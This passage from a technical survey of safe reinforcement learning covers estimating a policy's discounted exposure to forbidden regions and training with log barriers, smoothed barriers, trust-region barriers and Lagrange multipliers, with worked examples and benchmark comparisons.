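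The requirement in the last row can be relaxed. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns h from a sensor that reports only safe or unsafe, together with a learned model of the dynamics, but the agent then has to collect examples of unsafe states. A filter can also fail if its dynamics model is poor. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter with learned dynamics kept a balancing task safe after the first 20,000 training steps, but it never enforced the speed limits of two simulated running robots.

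An exposure barrier is enough on its own where the edge is harmless and a brief entry does little damage, as with the wet floor. Where the hazard may grow or the steering may get worse, computing the exposure on an enlarged region is sensible, since it keeps an explicit tolerance and needs little extra information. If a single entry is unacceptable and the dynamics are well known, a filter should come first. Filters like that of Wang and colleagues can still let the agent in when no command satisfies every constraint, so an exposure barrier can help in training by penalising policies that often end up inside this way.

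If entries are too rare to learn from, a distance signal can speed up learning without changing the best policy. We choose a bounded function Φ of the distance and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Over a run, the discounted terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can affect. Hao's distance term deliberately does not take this form, because it is meant to change the best policy. It lengthened the arm's path by about 19 per cent. With each of two other learning algorithms, 2 of 20 policies failed to learn to reach the goal.

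## Estimating exposure when states are continuous

The barrier's penalty, c/(δ − d(U)), depends on the current policy's exposure, d(U). On a small grid with known transition probabilities, we could calculate this exposure by solving the flow equation. But a robot's position and speed vary continuously, and its designers rarely know the transition probabilities, so they have to estimate exposure from runs. Counting visits is enough for one region known in advance. Estimation gets harder when the region isn't known until later, when every place has its own limit, or when the policy's exposure is close to the tolerance δ.

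### Counting steps in one region

To estimate the exposure to a single region U, we run the policy many times, add up (1 − γ)γᵗ over the steps t that the robot spends in U in each run, and average the totals. This works for states with any number of dimensions, because the calculation only uses whether the state is in U.

Stopping each run after H steps can make the exposure estimate too low by up to γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.00004 for runs of 1,000 steps but 0.13 for runs of 200 steps, more than twice a tolerance of 0.05. Keeping the limit below 0.001 requires runs of at least 688 steps.

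Barakat and colleagues describe a sampler that avoids this cut-off by ending each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and returning its last state. The share of returned states in U estimates the exposure, but more noisily than the discounted total, because each run contributes only a 1 (in U) or a 0 (outside it). At an exposure of 0.04, these values have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The discounted total averages them over all possible stopping times, so its variance is never higher.

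A *cost critic* is a network that predicts the discounted number of future steps in U from the current state and action. Its average prediction at the start of a run, times 1 − γ, is the estimated exposure. The critic can learn from single steps by matching each prediction to the current cost plus γ times the next prediction, so it can reuse old data and does not need complete runs. Averaging over more runs does not remove bias in the network's predictions. At γ = 0.99, a critic that predicts four discounted steps in U when the true number is five underestimates the exposure by 0.01. Some training methods therefore use deliberately pessimistic critics.

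Barakat and colleagues point out that an objective linear in the occupancy, such as expected return, requires no estimate of the occupancy, because its shadow reward is the same for every policy. The barrier requires an estimate only of d(U).

### When one number is not enough

Some tasks need more of the occupancy measure, such as scoring a policy against a region marked out after training. The simplest way to do this is to save the positions from the original runs, which comes to 400,000 coordinates for 200 runs of 1,000 steps on a flat floor. For a new region, we add up the saved positions inside it, weighting each by its time step. The log has to include whatever defines the region, so a log of positions can't be used to check a ban on high speed. The environment must also still respond to actions as it did during the original runs.

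Chehade and colleagues reran their policies whenever the region changed, because the risk they had stored was the probability of hitting the old region. They note that a stored occupancy would have let them compute exposure to the new region without rerunning. A position log that keeps the runs separate also gives the new hit probability.

Other tasks need the density itself. The KL divergence from a reference behaviour depends on the log ratio of two occupancies at each state and action, which a list of visited points does not supply. A limit on how densely the agent may visit each place also requires the density.

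### Histograms

The oldest estimator divides the state space into cells and adds γᵗ to a cell for each visit at step t. Zhang and colleagues used it in their safe-navigation experiment, where the state was a position in a square. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 80 cells along each axis, a two-dimensional space has 6,400 cells, and a four-dimensional one, such as the state space of a cart balancing a pole, has about 41 million.

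A grid also blurs the edge of the region. Suppose a 4 m square room is divided into 80 × 80 cells, each 5 cm wide, and U is a circle with a radius of 0.18 m. U has the area of about 41 cells, but its edge passes through about 29. If the robot spends its time evenly across that area, counting only the cells wholly inside U gives roughly half the exposure we get by counting every cell U touches. Counting the saved positions that fall inside U avoids this problem.

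Chehade and colleagues measured how much data a histogram needs for one trained policy in Safety-Gymnasium. They ran the policy for 1,000 steps at a time and recorded its discounted time in an 80 × 80 histogram. The axes were two *successor features*, learned predictions of quantities the policy will accumulate later, here progress towards the goal and cost. They took the histogram after 200 runs as the reference and measured its *total-variation distance* from the histograms after 50 and 100 runs. This distance is the largest difference between the shares that two distributions give to any set of cells.

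| Runs | Time | Distance to the 200-run histogram | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 s | 0.0128 | 0.0061 to 0.0195 |
| 100 | 94 s | 0.0021 | 0 to 0.0045 |
| 200 | 188 s | reference | |

Each figure is an average over five repetitions. Every run took about 0.94 seconds, so running each of the 39 policies in their library 200 times in sequence would take about two hours.

The total variation distance also bounds the error in the exposure to any region made of whole cells. A distance of 0.0128 is larger than a slack of 0.01, while 0.0021 is about a fifth of it. The true errors are probably larger than the table suggests, because the reference is itself an estimate and includes the runs it is compared with. For independent runs, this makes the 100-run distance too small by a factor of about 1.4. The sixfold drop between 50 and 100 runs is much steeper than the factor of 1.7 that independent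 runs would give, although the intervals are wide enough to allow 1.7.

The choice of axes is a bigger limitation for exposure. Two positions on opposite sides of a room can have the same predicted progress and cost, and then they share a cell even if only one is in U. This histogram can show how stable the estimate of a policy's general behaviour is, but we can't use it to estimate the exposure to a newly drawn circle.

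### Fitting a density by maximum likelihood

Barakat and colleagues replace the table with a model that has m adjustable parameters, such as a mixture of Gaussian bumps whose positions and widths a neural network sets. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Collect states with the random-stopping sampler.
2. Adjust the model's parameters to make the average logarithm of its density at those states as high as possible. Multiply the fitted density by π(a | s), which is known, to get the occupancy of each state and action.
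3. Compute the shadow reward from the fitted occupancy, which the algorithm needs only at the states and actions it visits.
4. Collect new runs and update the policy with that shadow reward.

The algorithm fits a density because the usual way of training a critic does not work for occupancy. A critic's target depends on the next state, which the agent observes by taking a step. The flow equation defines a state's occupancy in terms of all the states that could have come before it, and the agent can't sample those by acting.

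An earlier method by Barakat, Fatkhullin and He fitted the occupancy by least squares. Barakat and colleagues show why this fails in large spaces. Suppose the true occupancy is uniform over 10,000 states, and the model assigns double the correct probability to half of them and zero to the rest. The mean squared error is 0.00000001, so the fit looks almost perfect. If U lies in the half assigned zero and its true exposure is 0.05, the model estimates that exposure as zero. Maximum likelihood rules out this model because the model gives zero probability to states that the agent has visited.

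Their error bound depends on m instead of the number of states. With n independent states, and with probability at least 1 − p, the sum of the absolute errors in the occupancy is at most

6 √(12 m log(2Bn/p) / n),

where B depends on the range of the parameters and on how fast the density changes with them. The model must be able to represent the true occupancy exactly. The error in exposure is at most half the sum.

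The bound is very loose in practice. With m = 100, p = 0.05 and B set to 1, guaranteeing an exposure error below 0.005 takes about 12 billion states. The inequality in the proof has a constant of nearly 1 instead of 6, which reduces this to about 280 million. For a single region with an exposure of about 0.04, counting reaches the same accuracy with about 6,000 independent states, though the model's guarantee is much stronger because it covers every region at once.

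Barakat and colleagues tested the method on learning from demonstrations, where the agent has to match an expert's occupancy. On grids, a count-based method did fairly well with 100 states but fell well behind the fitted model with 1,000 and 10,000. In a continuous task where several agents have to reach different landmarks, dividing the space into cells gave clearly worse results than the fitted model. In a StarCraft II combat task with three units against four, the count-based method required too much computation, so there was no baseline. Barakat and colleagues describe these experiments as a proof of concept. The comparisons measure task performance, which is only indirect evidence that the fitted densities are accurate.

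Estimates of exposure need to be most accurate at the edge of U, where a smooth model is weakest. Suppose the robot steers perfectly and spends 20 per cent of its time 5 cm outside the wet patch, without ever entering it, so its true exposure is 0. If the model covers that path with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 10 cm, it places 31 per cent of that time inside the patch, and the estimated exposure is 0.062. With a tolerance of 0.05, the barrier would be infinite even though the robot never touches the wet floor.

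*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* applied the same kind of model, a mixture of 16 Gaussians, to two continuous tasks. The agent had to spread its time as widely as possible, an objective that requires a density. In one task, a cart had to swing up a pole while staying within a strip 4 m wide. In the last 500 training rounds over five seeds, 94 per cent of the saved policies were within 0.01 of the cost limit, compared with 53 per cent for a method that adjusts a multiplier. The paper's quadratic penalty stays finite beyond the limit, so a bad density estimate spoils an update but never makes the objective undefined. In the other task, a limit on the KL divergence kept a moving point close to a reference policy that always headed for the centre. As the limit was loosened, the point covered more of the area.

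### Limits on density everywhere

Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put limits on the density itself. Every state s has a minimum and a maximum discounted visit density, and the agent maximises return within them. Their algorithm gives each state two multipliers, σ₊(s) and σ₋(s), both zero at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Replace the reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s).
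2. Train the policy on the new reward with any standard algorithm.
3. Run the policy and estimate its visit density.
4. Raise σ₊ where the density is above its maximum and lower it where it is below, but never below zero. Adjust σ₋ in the same way for the minimum.

The algorithm stops when every density is within its limits and the multipliers are zero wherever a limit does not bind. For continuous states, step 3 uses a *kernel density estimate*, which replaces every visited point with a small bump and adds up the bumps. This blurs the edge of a region, as Gaussian mixtures do. The algorithm stores the multipliers at sampled states and interpolates between them.

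The penalty σ₊ has the same role as the barrier's c/(δ − d(U)), but it starts at zero and rises only after the policy has broken a limit, so Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations early in training. The barrier, by contrast, penalizes steps in U from the first update.

They acknowledge that a single state needs no new method, because a cost of 1 there and 0 elsewhere is enough. Their argument concerns problems where each of very many states has its own limit, which would need one cost function per state. A single forbidden region needs only one cost function. Replacing its tolerance with a density limit also changes the problem. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 allows five discounted visits to U. Spread over a region of 0.5 m², that is 10 visits per square metre. A robot that crosses along a narrow strip of 0.1 m² and makes all five visits there has a density of 50, so a uniform density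 limit of 10 would forbid a route that the tolerance allows.

The tests compared the density method with three methods that limit total cost, on both kinds of problem, with 10 trials each. In a simulation of electric vehicles in Manhattan with 137 charging stations, only the density method kept the number of vehicles at the stations below the limits. All the methods kept enough energy in the vehicles, and the density method had the highest reward. In a task where a simulated drone had to spray different amounts of pesticide on five parts of a field, the density method covered the largest share of the land correctly in the fewest steps. While staying within the limits, it also earned more reward than the others on a motor that must not overheat, and generally on five locomotion and navigation tasks, two of them from Safety Gym. Each of those five tasks limits one total cost or probability,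 which the other methods can express directly, so the gains there probably come from differences in training rather than from density limits.

*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) extends the idea by bounding the density of state-action pairs as well as states, again by modifying the reward. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses conditional limits, of the form "if this holds, that must hold too". The 2021 algorithm could not express these, so the comparison had to split each one into two density limits. Lin and colleagues drop the multipliers and subtract a quadratic penalty for every state whose density leaves its range at a given time step. This penalty has a bounded gradient, so it satisfies the smoothness conditions that the log barrier does not.

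### Sampling error close to the limit

A small error in exposure can cause a large error in the charge. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the true exposure is 0.04, so the slack is 0.01. If the discounted time in U has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, an average over 400 runs has a standard error of 0.1/√400 = 0.005, which is half the slack. The table gives the charge per step in U, with return measured as an average per discounted step.

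| Error in the estimate | Estimated exposure | Estimated slack | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors too low | 0.030 | 0.020 | 50c |
| One too low | 0.035 | 0.015 | 67c |
| None | 0.040 | 0.010 | 100c |
| One too high | 0.045 | 0.005 | 200c |
| Two too high | 0.050 | 0 | undefined |

If the errors are normally distributed, about 2.3 per cent of batches give an estimate of 0.05 or more. Over 1,000 updates at this exposure, the barrier would be undefined about 23 times, although the policy was always within its limit.

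The errors do not cancel either. If the estimate is one standard error too high half the time and one too low the other half, the average charge is 133c instead of the correct 100c. Noise therefore makes the agent more cautious on average than c alone would. Using the same runs for the charge and the policy gradient adds a second bias, because a batch that happens to enter U often has both a higher charge and more steps to apply it to. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* identifies this dependence in its own method and proves that the bias stays small, but the proof assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate.

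Adding runs reduces the standard error slowly. Cutting it to 0.001, a tenth of the slack, takes 10,000 runs. At the 0.94 seconds per run that Chehade and colleagues measured, a single update takes about 6 minutes with 400 runs and 2.6 hours with 10,000. For a fixed accuracy relative to the slack, the number of runs needed grows as one over the square of the slack. In the example with a short and a long route, the slack is c/40, so cutting c tenfold lowers the loss of return tenfold but requires 100 times as many runs.

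Averaging over recent batches requires fewer new runs. Ten batches of 400 runs reduce the standard error to 0.0016 if the policy hardly changes between them. If its exposure rises by 0.002 per update, the average is 0.009 too low, which is nearly the whole slack.

*Clipping* the estimated slack at a floor, say 0.002, caps the charge at 500c and has the same effect on it as the tangent-line extension described earlier. An exposure estimate above the limit then produces a strong push away from U instead of a failed update. Clipping does not correct exposure estimates that are too low, which are the dangerous ones because they let the agent drift over the limit at a low charge.

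A *confidence margin* guards against underestimates of exposure. We add 1.645 standard errors, here 0.008, to the estimate, and the true exposure is below the resulting upper bound in about 95 per cent of batches. The agent must then keep its estimate below 0.042 instead of 0.05. A policy with a true exposure of 0.04 would fail that test in 36 per cent of batches, so without clipping, the margin makes the barrier undefined much more often until the agent backs away from the limit. The margin also lowers return, because the agent gives up part of its tolerance to cover the uncertainty.

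When no run enters U, the estimated exposure and its standard error are both zero, so the margin is misleadingly zero too. We can instead bound the hit probability, which exposure can't exceed. If none of 400 runs enters U, the hit probability is below about 0.0075 with 95 per cent confidence.

The margin is also valid for only one policy at a time. If we test 20 trained policies whose true exposure is exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one of them passes is 64 per cent. The policy we pick therefore needs a second test on new runs.

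## Training a policy with a log barrier

Most research on training under a safety limit uses expected cost instead of exposure. For a cost of 1 inside U and 0 outside, with the budget b = δ/(1 − γ), the two barriers differ only by a constant:

−log(b − d(U)/(1 − γ)) = −log(δ − d(U)) + log(1 − γ).

Results for one barrier therefore hold for the other. When a benchmark limits the undiscounted count of costly steps, for example to 25 in a run of 1,000, the barrier applies to the undiscounted fraction of steps in U, again up to a constant. In the speed-limited tasks below, U is the set of states where the robot moves too fast.

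### Adding the barrier to a standard algorithm

Liu and colleagues built interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) on PPO. In each round, PPO runs the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average, and takes several gradient steps towards the better actions. Its objective excludes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a fixed ratio, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. IPO adds c log(b − cost) to this objective for each cost limit b and otherwise leaves PPO unchanged.

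Liu and colleagues first tested IPO on three tasks with limits on discounted cost. In Point-Gather, a simulated robot earns reward for collecting two apples among eight bombs and may collect at most 0.1 bombs per run on average. In Point-Circle, it drives in circles without leaving a safe zone, with a limit of 5. In the third task, a two-legged runner has to keep its speed below 1, with a limit of 50. They averaged ten runs with different seeds and compared IPO with CPO and with PDO, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower cost. PDO ended as well as IPO on Point-Gather, though with larger swings during training, and was the worst of the three on Point-Circle, where its starting multiplier was a poor choice.

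The barrier's benefit was clearest when Liu and colleagues raised the bomb limit to 1, which is so loose that IPO and CPO both earned almost as much as algorithms with no limit. CPO's policies collected about one bomb per run and IPO's about 0.25. In one fixed layout, CPO's robot drove through the same bomb nearly every time, while IPO's went round it. The barrier's slope is never zero, so it discourages collecting bombs that bring no reward, whereas CPO restricts an update only when the update would break the limit.

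Liu and colleagues found c fairly easy to tune. They start with c equal to one over the highest possible discounted return and reach a suitable value in a few trials.

IPO must start from a policy whose cost is below the limit, but the published algorithm has no step for finding one. In Point-Gather, the randomly initialised policy collected about 0.8 bombs, eight times the stricter limit. The logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the limit, so the results for the stricter limit must depend partly on how the code handled that case.

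### A step size that leaves some slack

The theory of the log barrier assumes that training stays inside the limit, but IPO's learning rate does not depend on how much slack is left. An update that is harmless far from the limit can use up all the slack near it. Ni and Kamgarpour maximise the same objective but recalculate the step size before every update. They use LB-SGD, which Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024) designed in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* for tuning systems that must stay safe during tuning.

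In each round, the algorithm runs the policy n times and estimates the slack, the gradient of the return, and the gradient of the slack. It combines them into the gradient of the barrier objective. If the norm of that gradient is below c/2, training stops. Otherwise, the algorithm takes one step along it.

Two caps limit the step. To state the more important one, let z be a deliberately low estimate of the slack, let β be a deliberately high estimate of how fast the slack changes along the step, and let M be a bound on how quickly that rate can itself change. The policy's parameters may move by at most

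z / (√(Mz) + 2β).

Over a distance x, the slack z falls by at most βx + Mx²/2. When x equals the cap, this bound is at most z/2 for any β and M. So if the estimates hold, no update reduces the slack by more than half.

In the two-route example, the doubled update raised the share of runs on the short route from 28.8 to 47.8 per cent. Under this cap, it would have stopped at 39.4 per cent.

The other cap is one over a local estimate of the objective's curvature, which keeps an update from overshooting the peak. The estimate includes M, and for policies stored as a table of softmax probabilities the worst-case M is 2/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this caps the step size at 0.00005 even far from the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour also describe how to estimate the constants from runs, which may allow larger steps.

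Their theorem guarantees that the final policy's return is within about ε of the best, plus an error that depends on what the policy class can represent. The number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many. The fastest comparable method needs 1/ε⁴, but it guarantees only that violations average out to zero over training. The extra samples are needed to estimate the gradient near the limit. An error e in the slack changes 1/slack by about e/slack², so a fixed accuracy requires a number of runs that grows as 1/slack⁴. With one limit, the bound also includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)²². At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10⁴⁴, so the theorem gives the rate of improvement but no usable number of runs.

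Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a 6 × 6 grid with γ = 0.7 and two forbidden strips. Moves went in a random wrong direction 10 per cent of the time. Each strip had its own limit, equivalent to a tolerance of 0.06. They compared LB-SGD with IPO and with RPG-PD, a multiplier method, over ten repetitions, using 3,000 runs per update for the two barrier methods. All three stayed within the limits, but IPO and RPG-PD needed step sizes tuned by hand, while LB-SGD set its own automatically. After 4,000 updates, RPG-PD was about 0.5 from the limit on discounted cost, and LB-SGD about 0.02. A well-tuned IPO learned faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best return.

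### Continuing the penalty past the limit

Neither method can calculate its penalty once a policy is over the limit. At the University of Freiburg, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, replaced the last stretch of the logarithm with its tangent line. With slack now measured in units of cost, the weighted penalty is

−c log(slack), if slack ≥ c², and

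c − slack/c − 2c log c, if slack < c².

Both formulas give the same value and slope at slack = c². Below that point, including when slack is negative, each extra unit of cost adds 1/c to the penalty.

Because the penalty switches to a straight line at a slack of c², the best policy depends on the unit of cost, unlike with the plain barrier. In the two-route example, let c = 0.4. If we measure cost in discounted steps, the budget is 5, the switch comes at a slack of 0.16, and the steepest slope is 2.5 per step. A step inside U is worth only 0.4, so the best policy keeps a slack of one step, as it does with the plain barrier. If we measure cost as exposure, the slack never exceeds 0.05, so the penalty is a straight line with a slope of 2.5. A unit of exposure is worth 40, so the robot takes the short route every time.

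Their algorithm, CSAC-LB, also replaces any cost below the limit with the limit itself and then adds 1 to the slack, so the penalty is constant inside the limit and rises only beyond it. Zhang and colleagues made this change because the small slope inside the limit can lead to a suboptimal policy. However, that slope is what made IPO's robot avoid needless bombs, and without it the penalty is closer to a hinge penalty than to a barrier. With their setting of c = 0.5, the slope is 0.5 just past the limit and reaches 2 at an excess of 0.75.

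They state, omitting the proof, that this penalty leaves the optimal value unchanged. That can't hold in general, because if each unit of cost above the limit added 4 to the return, a slope of 2 would not stop the agent. The penalty also applies to predicted future cost at each sampled state and action, not to the average over runs, so a robot about to cross the wet patch can incur it even if the policy's overall exposure is within the tolerance.

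CSAC-LB is built on SAC, which rewards some randomness in the agent's actions and learns from stored past experience. A cost critic trained this way tends to predict too little cost, because the agent favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026) identify this underestimation and exploration that ignores cost as the two main causes of violations in such methods. In the journal version of the CSAC-LB paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train two cost critics and use the higher prediction. If the two critics' errors were independent and normally distributed, this would raise the predicted cost by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Critics trained on the same data share many of their errors, so the real correction is probably smaller.

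The 2024 experiments used five seeds and three baselines: SAC with a fixed penalty for violations, SAC-Lag and WCSAC. In a Safety Gym task where a robot drives to goals past hazards, SAC and WCSAC broke the limit less often than CSAC-LB, but only because their robots stayed where they started. SAC-Lag learned to reach the goals, then got worse. Violations were rare in this task, so its multiplier shrank almost to zero and the agent began to ignore the limit.

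The other tasks required a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.375 or 0.9 m/s, within 20 per cent of the target speed, using as little energy as possible. CSAC-LB was the only algorithm to learn both speeds. At the higher speed, SAC's robot accelerated and fell over, SAC-Lag's stayed in its starting pose, and some WCSAC runs stopped about a fifth of the way through because of numerical errors. On a real robot, only CSAC-LB's policy walked without further training. The cost in these tasks grows with the speed error, so the results are about constrained training in general, not exposure.

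*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* uses the same smoothed formula but applies the penalty inside the limit. It updates the policy with a *trust region*, a cap on how different the new policy may be from the old one. Near the limit, it also gives a bonus for actions whose effect on cost is large compared with the slack. The formula takes the absolute value of the effect, so an action that raises cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount, although the paper presents the bonus as a way to keep the agent inside the limit. The bonus also adds a term to the bound on lost return.

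The experiments trained simulated robots under speed limits, with six seeds per method. Each cost limit was half the cost of an agent trained without a limit. The table compares the proposed method with two of the six baselines.

| Robot | Cost limit | IPO, return / cost | TRPO-Lag, return / cost | Proactive method, return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,342 / 239 |
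| Walker | 333 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,747 / 432 |

The proactive method was the only one of the three within the cost limit on all four robots. IPO earned more reward on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit. The limits are very loose compared with the usual 25, so these results give little information about how the method behaves when the tolerance is small. In two further tasks, in which robots drove in circles inside a boundary, the proactive method's cost stayed below the limit throughout training.

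### Putting the limit into the trust region

Every method so far changes the objective, so it gives up some return or relies on a large enough penalty. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise argues that barrier methods need careful tuning or a gradual reduction of the penalty. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) leaves the objective unchanged and puts the barrier into the trust region.

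TRPO, the algorithm they start from, maximises estimated return subject to a cap on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. Their version, C-TRPO, adds a second term to the divergence. If the barrier function is −log and q is the new slack divided by the old slack, the added term is

β (q − 1 − log q),

where β is a weight. The term is zero if the slack does not change and infinite if the slack falls to zero. It depends only on the ratio, so going from 0.05 to 0.025 uses as much of the allowance as going from 0.01 to 0.005. With β = 1 and a cap of 0.01, one update can use at most about 13 per cent of the slack. C-TRPO can approach the limit as closely as the reward justifies, but in ever smaller steps, and the constrained problem keeps its original solution.

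In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues replaced this function with x log x, where x is the slack, and got better results. In the form that the algorithm computes, reaching the limit then adds only a finite amount to the divergence, β times the old slack. With the cap of 0.01 and β = 1, an update could use up all the slack once it was below 0.01 in the exposure units of their definitions.

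If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, C-TRPO ignores the reward and only reduces cost. It resumes normal training when the cost is below 80 per cent of the limit, because a policy that resumed normal training at the limit could get stuck there.

They tested C-TRPO against nine other algorithms on four navigation and four speed-limited tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Pooled over the tasks, C-TRPO's final cost was under the limit, while CPO's was not, and its return was close to the best. They also measured *cost regret*, the total amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training. C-TRPO had clearly lower cost regret than the other algorithms with high returns. P3O, which uses a fixed hinge penalty, had the lowest cost regret, but its final cost was far below the limit and its return was lower.

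### Why multiplier methods overshoot

The usual alternative to a barrier is a single multiplier λ on total cost, which rises and falls during training like Qin and colleagues' density multipliers. λ is in effect a running total of past violations, so it reaches the required value only after the policy has broken the limit for some time.

We can see this in the two-route example by replacing the barrier with a multiplier λ that starts at zero and rises by 200 for each unit of excess exposure. The policy updates are the same size as in the earlier barrier table, and the correct value of λ is 40.

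| Updates so far | Runs on the short route | Exposure | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.054 | 0 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.100 | 13 |
| 9 | 100% | 0.100 | 43 |
| 12 | 82% | 0.082 | 71 |
| 15 | 33% | 0.033 | 82 |
| 18 | 0% | 0 | 61 |

Twelve policies in a row exceed the tolerance of 0.05. The multiplier λ passes 40 by the ninth update but keeps rising because the exposure is still too high, and it reaches twice its correct value. The robot then abandons the short route for five policies until λ falls below 40 again, and a new cycle begins. Updating λ more slowly would reduce the overshoot but leave the policy over the limit for longer at the start.

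The barrier penalty depends on the current slack, not on past values. In the same example, the robot never exceeded the limit with the barrier, even when larger updates caused oscillation.

Multiplier methods can also respond to the present excess. CPPO-PID uses a PID controller, a standard control-engineering tool that adds the current excess and its rate of change to the running total. The *Case Study* of OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, trained four algorithms on four tasks with five seeds each. PPO-Lag, the plain multiplier version of PPO, swung widely, and the PID controller markedly reduced the extremes. *CSPO* keeps the multiplier and adds a correction only when the policy is over the limit. The correction is smaller where cost changes steeply with the policy, because a large correction there would overshoot.

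### Comparisons by other researchers

A paper's proposed method usually wins its comparisons, so results from researchers who are not proposing a barrier method are more informative. *CSPO* tests IPO, C-TRPO and both kinds of multiplier on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. It reports the interquartile mean of return and cost over the last 100 rounds of training.

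| Task | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | IPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,270 / 30.4 | 5,451 / 15.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 1,826 / 23.8 | 2,749 / 15.3 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 186 / 27.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 |
| Swimmer | 64 / 30.5 | 67 / 24.7 | 45 / 25.6 | 68 / 16.5 |
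| CarButton | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 1.1 / 34.7 | 0.7 / 34.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 6.5 / 28.9 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 19.3 / 24.8 |

IPO finished over the limit on eight tasks, while each multiplier method did so on four. The barrier objective is undefined beyond the limit, so a policy that exceeds it can't be a solution to IPO's optimization problem. The excess must come from errors in the estimated cost, updates that were too large, or whatever rule the code applies once the cost reaches the limit. The proactive paper shows the same pattern, with IPO over the limit on three of four robots.

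C-TRPO did better, exceeding the limit on three tasks and staying well inside it on four of the five speed-limited ones. But all three failures were among the four navigation tasks, which have places to avoid. Milosevic and colleagues' finding that C-TRPO ends within the limit comes from pooled results, in which wide margins on the speed tasks can hide excesses on the navigation tasks. PPO-Lag met the limit on both tasks with the Point robot and had a higher return than C-TRPO on each.

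On this evidence, a plain log barrier does not keep policies within a limit better than a multiplier does, and a barrier in the trust region helps mainly with speed limits. But five seeds leave wide margins of error, and several of the excesses over the limit are under two steps. *CSPO* also proposes a multiplier method, so its comparison may be biased against barriers, although there is no obvious reason for it to favour IPO over C-TRPO. The CSPO algorithm met the limit on all nine tasks, but with a setting chosen separately for speed and navigation tasks. The comparison did not include CSAC-LB or the proactive method.

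### Is the agent safe while it trains?

A barrier is often recommended for agents that learn on real equipment, where the policies tried during training matter as much as the final one. Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training". The theorem behind this claim assumes infinitely small updates, exact gradients, finite states and actions, and a policy class that can represent every policy. In their experiments, C-TRPO's cost regret was above zero, which means it broke the limit during training. *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes the same observation about methods with guarantees in general.

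Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee is closer to real training because it allows for noisy estimates and finite-size updates. If four conditions hold, then with high probability every policy from the first to the last has a slack of at least a constant times c.

The first policy must be known to have slack. This may be easy for a mobile robot, since standing still by the door gives an exposure of zero and leaves the whole tolerance unused. But the policy must have slack with its exploration noise included, and a walking robot has no such obvious starting point. CSAC-LB and the proactive method can start from any policy, but then they offer no safety early in training. Zhang and colleagues say that they aim to explore the edge of the safe region, not to avoid violations during training.

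The estimates of slack must be accurate at every update. The guarantee depends on the sum of the failure probabilities over all updates, so 95 per cent confidence over 4,000 updates allows each one a failure probability of only 0.0000125. Each update then needs only about three times as many runs as it would for 95 per cent confidence in that update alone, because the number of runs grows logarithmically as this probability shrinks. Reducing the slack has a larger effect, since halving it takes 16 times as many runs for the same accuracy in the gradient.

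The step size must follow the rule, which requires valid bounds on the curvature of return and cost as functions of the policy. These bounds are known for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, but for a neural network they have to be estimated from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

Finally, whenever a policy is close to the limit, some small change to it must raise the slack at a minimum rate. Otherwise, training can reduce the slack to about e^(−1/c). In the grid experiment, where c = 0.01, that is e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to measure with any feasible number of runs.

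Ni and Kamgarpour note that all three of their algorithms may occasionally take a bad step and produce a policy over the limit. Even on a 6 × 6 grid, when the algorithm did not recover by itself, they had to return to an earlier policy, collect more runs with it and take a smaller step. This is sensible for any barrier method, but it corrects a violation only after the policy has run.

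## Reusing trained policies when a new forbidden region appears

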